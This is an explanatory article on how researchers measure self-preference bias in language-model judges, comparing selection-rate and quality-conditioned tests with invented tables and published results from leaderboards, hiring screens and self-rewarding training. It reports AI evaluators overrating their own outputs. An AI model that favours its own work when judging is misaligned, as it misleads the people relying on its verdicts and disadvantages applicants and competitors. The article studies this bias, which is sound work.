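# Testing whether AI evaluators and rankers favour their own outputs: selection rates and quality-conditioned comparisons

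## AI systems that judge their own work, and how bias is measured

Self-preference bias is the tendency of an AI system to favour a text more than its quality warrants, because the system wrote it or because it resembles the system's own writing. The problem is recent because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now grade text as well as produce it. They mark other models' answers, screen job applications and supply feedback used to train new models, and some of the text they judge is their own.

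Researchers have two ways to test whether a model favours its own outputs. They can compare how often it selects its own outputs with how often it selects those of others, or make the same comparison only among outputs that deserved to win. The same set of verdicts can show bias on one test but not on the other.

### Evaluators and rankers

An evaluator, or judge, is a language model asked to assess a text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic operation. The model receives the material together with a context, usually a prompt that sets out the criteria, and generates text that contains the verdict. In scoring, the verdict is a number, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. In pairwise choice, the model sees two answers to the same question and names the better one. Some prompts also allow a tie, and a few distinguish a tie between good answers from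 a tie between bad ones.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors (ten answers make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950). Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Most experiments on self-preference still use pairs. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) argue in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that people judge more consistently when they compare two texts than when they score one alone, and their test compares the model's verdicts with human ones. To capture the strength of a preference, they take the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and to "B" and divide each by their sum, so that a narrow preference counts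 for less than a strong one.

A ranker puts many items in order. It may be a language model that reads a whole list, a program that combines pairwise judgments into a ranking, or a retriever, the part of a search engine that scores documents against a query. Shortlisting is ranking with a cut-off. If only five of two hundred applications go forward, a preference too slight to notice in any single comparison can decide which ones make the shortlist.

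### Where a model meets its own text

On leaderboards the overlap is hard to avoid, because the models good enough to judge are usually also being tested. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which explains how that testing firm compares models, describes a test of office work in which a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash judges pairwise comparisons. The firm uses three judges to reduce bias toward submissions from the same model or family. But only one judge, drawn from the panel, decides each comparison, so a biased judge still decides about a third of them, and the other two cannot outvote it. In another of the firm's tests, which compares videos that models compose in code, Gemini 4 Argon is the only judge.

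A model can also be trained on its own judgments of its work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B judge its own responses and used those judgments as its training reward over three rounds. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to medical questions, with the model under training grading itself against written criteria. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, the model produces several lines of reasoning and a copy of it compares them in pairs. Each line's reward is its average result against the others, plus a reward for the outcome. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, cautions that giving one model both jobs can make it hard to ensure accurate rewards. Every candidate in these methods is the evaluator's own, so there are no outputs from other sources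 to compare them with. Any bias would have to be detected in another way, perhaps as a consistent preference for the model's usual style.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, start from the fact that applicants polish their résumés with language models while employers screen them with similar ones. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer might then gain an advantage over other applicants for reasons unrelated to qualifications.

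*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) addresses earlier findings that the retrievers used in search often rank machine-written passages above human-written ones of similar meaning. A retriever normally wrote neither passage, so "own output" applies here only in the looser sense of machine-written text in general.

### Favouritism or merit

A model that picks its own answer may be biased, or it may have written the better answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that beats a much weaker rival on every question. The model is right to prefer its own answer every time, but a test that looks only at its choices would classify it as biased. Quality can differ even when both texts contain the same facts. As Xu and colleagues note, one model may present a candidate's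 history more clearly than another, and an evaluator is right to reward that clarity.

Zheng and colleagues faced this ambiguity in an early report on models from 2023. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared the win rates awarded by models and by human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues declined to conclude that the bias existed. They also noted that a better-controlled experiment would require rewriting answers in another model's style without changing their quality, which is hard to do.

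A model can also favour its own answers while rarely choosing them as the best, so counting first places can miss the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge on the Real-POCQi test ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even judges whose answers rarely came first.

### Notation, and a table of invented counts

Take a pair of outputs, one from the evaluator and one from somebody else. Three letters describe each output:

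- S is the source: 1 if the evaluator wrote the output, 0 if not.
- Y is the quality label: 1 if the output really is the better of the two, according to whatever supplies the labels (people, an answer key, other models), and 0 if not.
- Y′ is the choice: 1 if the evaluator picks the output, 0 if not.

If ties are excluded, exactly one output in each pair has Y = 1, and exactly one has Y′ = 1. Two proportions then summarize a set of pairs. The self-win rate w, P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1), is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks its own output. The base rate π, P(Y = 1 | S = 1), is the share in which its own output is actually better.

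Here are 200 imaginary pairs.

| | Evaluator picks its own output | Evaluator picks the other output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output is better | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Other output is better | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The 108 are wins that the evaluator's outputs earned, and the 48 are defeats that it rightly conceded. In 12 pairs it passed over its own better work. The suspicious cell is the 32, where it chose its own output although the other was better. (Suspicious, but no proof of anything: an evaluator that can't tell good from bad will also land there, by plain error.)

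From the totals, w = 140/200 = 0.70 and π = 120/200 = 0.60, so the evaluator picks its own output ten percentage points more often than that output is labelled better. It picks 108 of its 120 better outputs, a legitimate self-preference rate of 90%. It also picks 32 of its 80 worse outputs, an illegitimate self-preference rate of 40%.

The selection-rate test uses only the bottom row, 140 against 60. The quality-conditioned test compares how often the evaluator picked the better output when that output was its own (108 out of 120, or 90%) and when it was not (48 out of 80, or 60%). An evaluator that always picks the better output would have the same bottom row if its own output were better in 140 of the pairs, but both of its error cells would be zero.

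### Two criteria from research on fair classifiers

Both tests come from work on discrimination against people. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into "accept" and "refuse". A classifier that learns from biased records tends to repeat the bias. Calders and colleagues, in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), looked for accurate classifiers whose predictions are independent of a chosen yes-or-no attribute. In lending, this means equal acceptance rates for two groups. Later writers call this criterion statistical parity or demographic parity.

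Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if the groups default at different rates, even a perfect predictor of default would violate it. Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Their stricter version, equalized odds, also requires this for people who would default.

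Wataoka and colleagues, and later Xu and colleagues, adapted group fairness measures to compare texts by who wrote them instead of people by group. The calculations are the same, but several of the reasons for them don't apply to authorship.

Equal selection rates are a suitable criterion when group membership should have no bearing on merit. Wataoka and colleagues state that the criterion assumes no inherent causal link between the attribute and the outcome. That is a strange assumption when the attribute is which model wrote a text, because some models write better than others, and leaderboards exist to rank them. An unequal selection rate is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, much weaker than it might be between two groups of borrowers.

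The labels are also less reliable than in lending, where a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. No later event settles which of two summaries was better. Wataoka and colleagues acknowledge that equal opportunity is not an ideal standard if the labels are biased toward one group. They use it anyway, arguing that a model judge stands in for human judges and should therefore be measured against human verdicts. That is reasonable for chatbot answers but less so for mathematical proofs, where people may prefer an incorrect proof to a correct one.

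Whether a text counts as the evaluator's own depends on which model is judging, whereas a borrower's sex or race doesn't depend on the bank. A paragraph by GPT-4 is an own output when GPT-4 judges it and an outside output when Claude does, so experimenters can use a different judge on the same text as a control. Pairwise comparisons also constrain the selection rates. A bank can lend to both of two applicants, but an evaluator forced to choose one text from each pair must reject the other, so its selection rates for own and outside texts always add up to one.

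Hardt and colleagues observe that hiding a protected attribute from a classifier doesn't prevent bias, because other features reveal the attribute. Prose similarly reveals its author, at least to some degree. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about eight percent of the bias.

### Why studies show each pair in both orders

Language models comparing two answers often favour the one in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced two very similar answers, and then showing judges the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, mostly because Claude-v1 kept choosing whichever answer came first.

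Newer models generally show less position bias, though they vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of spring 2026, and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. Repeating the question does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge, was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

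The effect also varies with the task. It was a modest 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in that study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly favoured the second text when judging a set of news summaries. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 908 pairs, and it chose whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the two answers are close in quality. This complicates research on self-preference, which depends heavily on such pairs.

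*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that a model can be swayed by the order of the options even when it knows the answer. The models it tested had to tell a sound machine-learning study from a version with a planted flaw, and they often succeeded in only one of the two orders. In those cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had correctly described the flaw 92% of the time.

Position bias can distort a test of self-preference. Suppose an evaluator would pick its own output with probability p if position had no influence, and that putting this output first adds d to the probability while putting it second subtracts d. An experimenter who always puts the evaluator's output first will measure p + d and may mistake d for self-preference. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results gives ((p + d) + (p − d))/2 = p.

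Wataoka and colleagues averaged in this way. Zheng and colleagues preferred a more conservative rule, under which an answer wins only if it wins in both orders and anything else is a tie. Xu and colleagues showed each pair once, in random order, which requires half as many judgments, and the effect of order balances out over a large sample.

Averaging over both orders also pulls w toward 0.5 when position decides some of the pairs. If position alone decides 40% of the pairs, and the evaluator picks its own output three times in four in the other 60%, it wins exactly half of the position-driven pairs, so w = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. The rule that turns inconsistent verdicts into ties would drop those pairs and report 0.75 among the rest. Both figures are correct, but the first covers all pairs and the second only those with consistent verdicts. The difference between them can be as large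 as the self-preference that some studies try to detect.

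## Comparing how often each source is selected

The simplest test of self-preference compares two selection rates. With S for the source and Y′ for the choice, the selection-rate gap is

P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0),

the rate at which an evaluator picks its own outputs minus the rate at which it picks outputs from other sources. Statistical parity, applied to authorship, requires this gap to be zero. The quality label Y does not appear in the formula, so the criterion needs no ground truth, as Wataoka and colleagues point out. An experimenter can compute it for thousands of pairs without paying anyone to decide which text was better.

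### Gaps, win rates and "more likely"

When every pair contains one of the evaluator's own outputs and one from another source, and the evaluator must choose between them, the two selection rates add up to one. If w is the rate at which the evaluator picks its own output, the gap is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. It ranges from −1, if the evaluator never picks its own output, to 1, if it always does. In the invented table of 200 pairs, w was 0.70, so the gap was 0.40, or 40 percentage points. If the prompt allows ties, the formula still holds as long as each tie counts as half a win for each output.

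Published gaps are easy to misread without this identity. In their hiring experiment, Xu and colleagues found a gap of 97.6 points when GPT-4o chose between its own résumé summaries and human-written ones, which means a self-win rate of (1 + 0.976)/2, or 98.8%. Eight of their nine models had positive gaps, from 26 to 98 points, and they describe these models as "between 26% and 98% more likely" to select their own résumés. This wording understates the preference at both ends of the range, especially the top, because the gap is a difference between two rates, whereas "more likely" describes a ratio. GPT-4o picked its own summary 98.8 times for every 1.2 times it picked the human one, or about 82 times as often. At the low end, a gap of 26.1 points means 63% against 37%, so the model was about 71% more likely to pick its own.

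The gap is also noisier than either rate alone. Both rates come from the same choices, so the standard error of the gap is twice that of w, or 2√(w(1 − w)/n) for n independent pairs. With 200 pairs and no real preference, the standard error is about 7 points, and chance alone will often produce gaps of 10 points in either direction. Treating the two rates as separate samples would understate the standard error as 5 points.

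### When the evaluator gives scores

For an evaluator that scores texts one at a time, the equivalent of the gap is its average score for its own outputs minus its average score for the others. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) similarly defines statistical parity for scores given to people as equal averages across groups. The 2w − 1 identity has no counterpart here, because an evaluator can give high scores to every source.

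In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues compared how ten models scored their own selections and those of the other models. Each model chose 20 story elements from a common list of 200, and did so 30 times. All ten then scored the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others' 3.79, a gap of +1.09. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a gap of −0.90. Kimi's gap may partly reflect quality, since nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns against inferring self-bias from such a gap without accounting for quality.

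### The assumption of equal quality

For the gap in scores to measure bias, outputs from both sources need only be equally good on average. For the gap in choices to measure bias, each source must have the better output equally often. A judge that never errs picks its own output exactly when that output is better, so w equals the base rate π and the gap is 2π − 1, which is zero only if π = 0.5. Suppose a model's answers are slightly better than a rival's 70% of the time and much worse the other 30%. The two models may have the same average quality, but a perfect judge will still prefer the first model's answers in 70% of pairs.

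*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends checking whether groups have similar base rates before relying on statistical parity. In pairwise comparisons the two base rates are π and 1 − π, so they are similar only when π is close to one half. Checking this requires quality labels, which the test was meant to avoid using.

Two invented judges show how badly the test can fail. Each compares 200 pairs.

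| | Own output is better in | Picks own when it is better | Picks own when it is worse | Self-win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge that writes well | 160 pairs | 144 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 0.74 | 48 points |
| Biased judge that writes badly | 40 pairs | 36 (90%) | 64 (40%) | 0.50 | 0 points |

The fair judge picks the better output 90% of the time, whoever wrote it, and has a gap of 48 points only because it writes well. The biased judge picks its own output in 40% of the pairs where the other is better, but it writes so badly that these undeserved wins only bring its gap to zero. Its error rates match those of the evaluator in the earlier invented table, which had a gap of 40 points only because it wrote better.

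How often a judge prefers its own answers can be a poor guide to how much it overrates them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of competing answers, a gap of 98.8 points. But the eight judges as a group also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, and Opus scored its own answers only 0.02 higher than outside judges did on a scale from 0 to 5. It was not entirely fair, since it placed its answers about one rank higher than outside judges did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the others, a gap of −39.6 points, although it scored them 0.64 higher than outside judges did.

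The same study also had the models conduct consultations with simulated patients. When judges read only the first two turns, Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations ranked first overall, and the model preferred its own in 72.6% of comparisons. When judges read eight turns, its consultations ranked last, and it preferred its own in 29.9%. At every length, Qwen ranked its own consultations higher than outside judges did.

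### Designs that try to make the sources equal

Studies of hiring discrimination can guarantee equal quality by changing only the name on an application. In the 2007 experiment that inspired *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), Swedish employers received identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Authorship is harder to manipulate, because a different author would write different sentences.

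One solution is to vary only what the judge is told about authorship. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges the same selection of story elements twice, once labelled as the judge's own and once as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, while the true source made no significant difference. Quality is equal because the judge scores the same item under both labels. But the experiment measures how judges react to authorship labels, which many judges in practice do not see.

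Xu and colleagues held the candidate constant by having models write new summaries for existing résumés and leaving the rest of each résumé unchanged. One summary may still be better written than the other, and *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) suggests that this matters a good deal. Its field experiment offered writing help to a random group of the nearly half a million jobseekers it covered in an online labour market. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but the résumés of those offered help had fewer spelling and grammar errors, and employers hired more of these jobseekers. A model that polishes a résumé may improve it in the same way, and an evaluator that then prefers the polished version may be making the same choice that human employers would.

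Laurito and colleagues addressed this problem by having people make the choices as well. Models and human research assistants chose between products, or between scientific papers, based on descriptions written by a person or by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description about 88% of the time, while the research assistants did so 28% of the time. For papers the figures were 77% and 60%, and the human figure rises to 65% if "no preference" answers are excluded. Laurito and colleagues concluded that the product results showed discrimination, but they considered the paper results inconclusive because GPT-4 may simply write better abstracts. The human sample was small, but without it the two experiments would have looked similar.

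### Having two models judge each other

A crossed design avoids the need for equal quality. Two models, A and B, each write answers, and each then scores both sets. Suppose that a score is the sum of three things: the judge's general leniency, the quality of the answer, and a bonus if the answer is the judge's own. Call the average qualities q(A) and q(B) and the bonuses f(A) and f(B). Then the average score for A's answers minus the average score for B's is

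- q(A) − q(B) + f(A) when A is the judge, and
- q(A) − q(B) − f(B) when B is the judge.

Each judge's leniency has already cancelled out because it raises both of that judge's averages equally. Subtracting the second line from the first also removes quality, leaving f(A) + f(B), the sum of the two bonuses. Statisticians call this a difference of differences.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides figures for a worked example. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. These six configurations then graded every set of answers three times against a rubric, which included the official answer where one existed. Scores are fractions of full marks.

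| | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers | Luna's minus Sonnet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna as judge | 0.874 | 0.886 | −0.012 |
| Sonnet as judge | 0.861 | 0.864 | −0.003 |

The combined bonus is the difference of differences, −0.012 − (−0.003) = −0.009, which is less than one hundredth of full marks in size. Raising Luna's reasoning effort when it wrote the answers improved its marks by up to 0.143, about sixteen times as much. Lin treats the result as noise, which seems right.

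Lin also describes each model as marginally kinder to the other's answers. This is imprecise because Sonnet scored its own answers 0.003 higher than Luna's. The description fits both models only after adjusting for leniency and quality.

The comparison between Luna and Sonnet used the full rubric, which includes official answers that leave a judge little room for favouritism. Lin also tested grading with less of the rubric on 12 of the questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answers made no measurable difference. Removing both raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and made the judges agree much less. A model that shows no self-preference when grading with an answer key could still show some without one.

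The crossed design also works for choices, where leniency is not an issue. If A picks its own output over B's in 70% of pairs, and B picks A's output in 62% of the same pairs, text quality cannot explain the eight-percentage-point difference.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used this approach with four families of models and 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own text, so the study measures favouritism toward other models in the same family. They first compared how often each judge supported its own family with how often it supported the others. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi had a bias of −0.4. But the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with how well each family wrote. They then compared different judges' support for the same family's text. By this second measure, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, while Gemma had 8.4 and Llama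 3.4.

Other crossed comparisons have found less self-preference. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.80% and 2.63% relative to the other judges, while a Qwen judge was 2.78% harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which also subtracted human ratings of the same answers, detected no such preference in any of three families.

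### What the crossed design assumes

The subtraction works only if both judges apply the same criteria and use the same scale. Suppose A's answers are better than B's, and B scores A's answers 0.1 higher than its own. If A spreads its scores twice as widely, it will score its own answers 0.2 higher than B's. The difference of differences is then 0.1, although neither judge has favoured itself. If A's answers were worse by the same amount, the result would be −0.1.

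In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. A statistical model that adjusted for leniency and quality estimated self-preference at 0.181 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without those two. A judge that scores everything alike will seem to favour itself whenever other judges rate its work poorly, because it doesn't mark that work down.

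Ranks partly avoid the problem that some judges score more strictly than others, since every judge has the same places to assign. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, so its low scores evidently reflected strict use of the scale.

Differences in the evaluators' standards are harder to remove. If A rewards brevity and writes briefly, while B rewards thoroughness and writes at length, each will favour its own answers even if it applies the same standard to every answer, and the difference of differences will be positive. Whether this counts as self-preference depends on whether either standard is mistaken.

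Lin raises a related caveat that a study with only one model per family cannot separate self-preference from the identity of the model. Luna's verdicts might differ from Sonnet's because Luna recognizes something of its own, because OpenAI models share habits, or because Luna has some quirk as a grader. Testing more models from each family would help distinguish these explanations.

Comparing two models also measures only the sum of their self-preference bonuses. If Luna favoured itself by 0.050 and Sonnet marked itself down by 0.059, the sum would still be −0.009. That would be quite a coincidence, but ruling it out requires judges from outside both families.

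### Who gains and who loses

For some purposes, the cause of a gap in selection rates hardly matters. If an employer's model picks the résumé it wrote in 98.8% of pairs, applicants who write their own are at a severe disadvantage, whether the model is biased or merely writes better. The gap describes that disadvantage accurately without assuming anything about quality. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity. Statistical parity is a reasonable criterion for deciding where to investigate, but it is not enough to reach a conclusion.

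The same kind of description is useful to anyone running a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from the same model family as a competitor reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. A developer whose model loses because of this difference can reasonably object, whatever its cause.

An overall gap can hide differences between types of output. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) points out that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for subsets of it. For example, an evaluator might favour its own stories and reject its own proofs, yet have an overall gap of zero. Averaging over criteria can also hide differences. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick's average gap was only +0.04, but it scored its own selections 0.50 higher than the others for originality and 0.47 lower for coherence.

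## Comparing choices among outputs of equal merit

The selection-rate gap gave the wrong answer about two invented judges, a fair one that wrote well and a biased one that wrote badly. The quality-conditioned gap tells them apart by using the record of which output was better:

P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1).

For pairs, the gap is the rate at which an evaluator picks its own output when that output is better, minus the rate at which it picks the other output when the other is better. The gap is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for the fair judge and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for the biased one. Equal opportunity, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed for lending, requires the gap to be zero, so that the better output has the same chance of winning whether the evaluator or someone else wrote it.

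The gap ranges from −1, for an evaluator that always rejects its own output, to 1, for one that always picks it. It is zero both for an evaluator that never errs and for one that chooses at random, so a gap of zero is not evidence that an evaluator judges well.

### Two identities

Write L for the legitimate self-preference rate (how often the evaluator picks its own output when that is better) and U for the illegitimate, or undeserved, rate (how often it picks its own output when that is worse). If the other output is better, the evaluator either picks it or wrongly picks its own, so the second term of the gap is 1 − U. The gap is therefore

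L − (1 − U) = L + U − 1.

The gap is easier to interpret when written as U − (1 − L), where U is the rate of errors in the evaluator's own favour and 1 − L is the rate of errors against itself. In the first invented table, which has 200 pairs, the gap is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The difference between two error rates can't exceed the larger one, so an evaluator that errs at most 5% of the time in either direction can have a gap of at most five percentage points. Hardt and colleagues noted more generally that their criterion becomes easier to satisfy as a predictor becomes more accurate.

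Under forced choice, an evaluator that satisfies equal opportunity also satisfies equalized odds, the stricter criterion that additionally compares how often undeserving outputs win. The evaluator's own output wins undeservedly at rate U and the other output does so at rate 1 − L. The difference between these rates is U − (1 − L), the same as the difference for equal opportunity.

The second identity concerns the excess win rate, which is the self-win rate w minus the base rate π. The evaluator wins a share L of the pairs it deserves to win and a share U of the rest, so w = πL + (1 − π)U. Subtracting π gives

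w − π = (1 − π)U − π(1 − L).

Roytburg and colleagues state this identity for a judge's average probability of voting for itself. They call the first term "unearned credit" and the second "unrecognized merit". In the 200 invented pairs, the excess is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10.

Both measures start from the same two error rates and subtract one from the other. The quality-conditioned gap weights them equally, while the excess win rate weights each by the share of pairs in which the evaluator could make that error. If π is one half, the excess is half the gap. At other values of π, the two can differ in sign. An evaluator with the error rates just used, but whose output is better in 90% of pairs, still has a gap of 0.30, while its excess win rate is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.05.

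Roytburg and colleagues argue for studying only U, because unrecognized merit merely offsets the harm. They seem right about the harm, but U is also high for any careless judge, so it needs a baseline. The quality-conditioned gap uses the judge's rate of errors against itself as that baseline.

### GPT-4's verdicts in Chatbot Arena

Wataoka and colleagues introduced the quality-conditioned gap as a measure of self-preference and applied it to data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. Each of the dataset's 33,000 dialogues has two answers and a vote for one of them or for a tie. Eight of the competing models, all from 2023 or earlier, judged the stored answers.

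Wataoka and colleagues wanted to compare model judges with human judges, so they reported the selection-rate gap only to describe how highly each model rated itself. They warned against reading it as evidence of unfairness.

GPT-4's verdicts on pairs that included its own answer were as follows.

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
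| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so π = 0.876. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of them, so w = 0.899. The same choices produce three very different measures of self-preference.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | 2 × 0.899 − 1 | 0.80 |
| Quality-conditioned gap | 1,852/1,960 − 118/278 | 0.52 |
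| Excess win rate | (2,012 − 1,960)/2,238 | 0.02 |

(The selection-rate gap that Wataoka and colleagues report for GPT-4 is 0.749. They may have included pairs that people called ties, since parity needs no labels.)

Most of the selection-rate gap reflects merit. A judge that agreed with people about every pair would have a gap of 2π − 1, or 0.75. The remaining 0.05, which is twice the excess win rate, comes from GPT-4's disagreements with people.

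There were 268 such disagreements, 160 in GPT-4's favour and 108 against it. The excess win rate is the difference, 52, as a share of all pairs, and it is small because the two kinds of error largely cancel. The quality-conditioned gap instead divides each kind by the number of pairs in which it could occur. GPT-4 picked the rival's answer in 108 of the 1,960 pairs where people preferred its own (5.5%), and picked its own in 160 of the 278 where people preferred the rival's (57.6%).

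The excess of 0.02 makes GPT-4 look more impartial than it was. People preferred GPT-4's answers in 87.6% of the pairs, so a judge that always picked those answers, without reading anything, would have had an excess of only 0.124. That judge would also have agreed with people in 1,960 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,970 pairs, or 88%, which is only ten more.

If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the quality-conditioned gap is about three points, so chance can't explain a 52-point gap. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 278 pairs in the second row.

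Among the other judges, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two open models, also had substantial quality-conditioned gaps. The remaining five had gaps near zero, three of them slightly negative. The choice of measure matters for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose selection-rate gap was larger than Koala-13B's (0.191 against 0.175) but whose quality-conditioned gap was close to zero. It seems to have picked its own answers often mainly because people preferred them too.

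### Subtracting a reference win rate

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured the excess win rate directly. They call it the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. Two models answered the same instructions, and each judged both sets of answers in both orders. Three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, supplied the reference verdicts. None of the models in the main experiments came from the same families as these three. The figures here are for 500 general instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set.

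When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it picked its own 52.3% of the time, a selection-rate gap of 4.6 points in its favour. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A crossed comparison of the two judges would therefore find a combined self-preference of 2.3 points, but would not show how much each judge contributed. The reference models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5.

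Differences this small could be due to chance. If a judge and the reference disagreed about a fifth of the 500 pairs, the standard error of the excess win rate would be two percentage points. The result for Qwen is better read as a lack of evidence for self-preference than as evidence that Qwen is biased against its own outputs.

The effect of model size was much larger. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with the same Llama model. The excess win rate was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. In another comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 had an excess of 21.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.4 points at 70 billion. Chen and colleagues recommend using larger models as judges.

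The recommendation is sensible, but the smallest model's figure may have nothing to do with favouritism. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, so its excess win rate is 0.5 − π, where π is the share of comparisons its answers deserve to win. That share is very small for a tiny model against a 70-billion-parameter one, and if it were 8.3%, random choice alone would produce an excess of 41.7 points. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this model picked its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was worse.

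*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with objectively correct answers and found that stronger models preferred their own outputs more, though much of this preference was for outputs that really were better. This is compatible with the finding on size because the self-win rate is the base rate plus the excess. As a model improves, its base rate can rise by more than its excess falls.

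Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not reliably better judges. Chen and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The excess was 2.6 points for the ordinary version, 4.8 for a reasoning version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. QwQ's figure is low partly because the reference models already preferred its answers 92.4% of the time, which limited its possible excess to 7.6 points.

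The self-win rate and the reference win rate also have to treat ties in the same way. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Chen and colleagues lacked access to the model's probabilities, so they counted a pair as a tie whenever swapping the order changed the verdict. Haiku consistently picked its own answer in 51.8% of pairs and the other answer in 1.8%. Its self-win rate is 96.6% if ties are excluded, above the reference rate of 88.0%, but 75.0% if each tie counts as half a win, 13 points below the reference. Chen and colleagues rightly called for better data before drawing a conclusion.

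They also compared the reference models' judgments with people's on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The reference models preferred the larger model's answers 66% of the time and people 63%, but the two agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. The excess win rate depends only on the totals, so a reference can be useful even when many of its individual labels are doubtful. Wrong labels can distort the quality-conditioned gap, however, because it uses each pair's label to decide which rate the pair belongs to.

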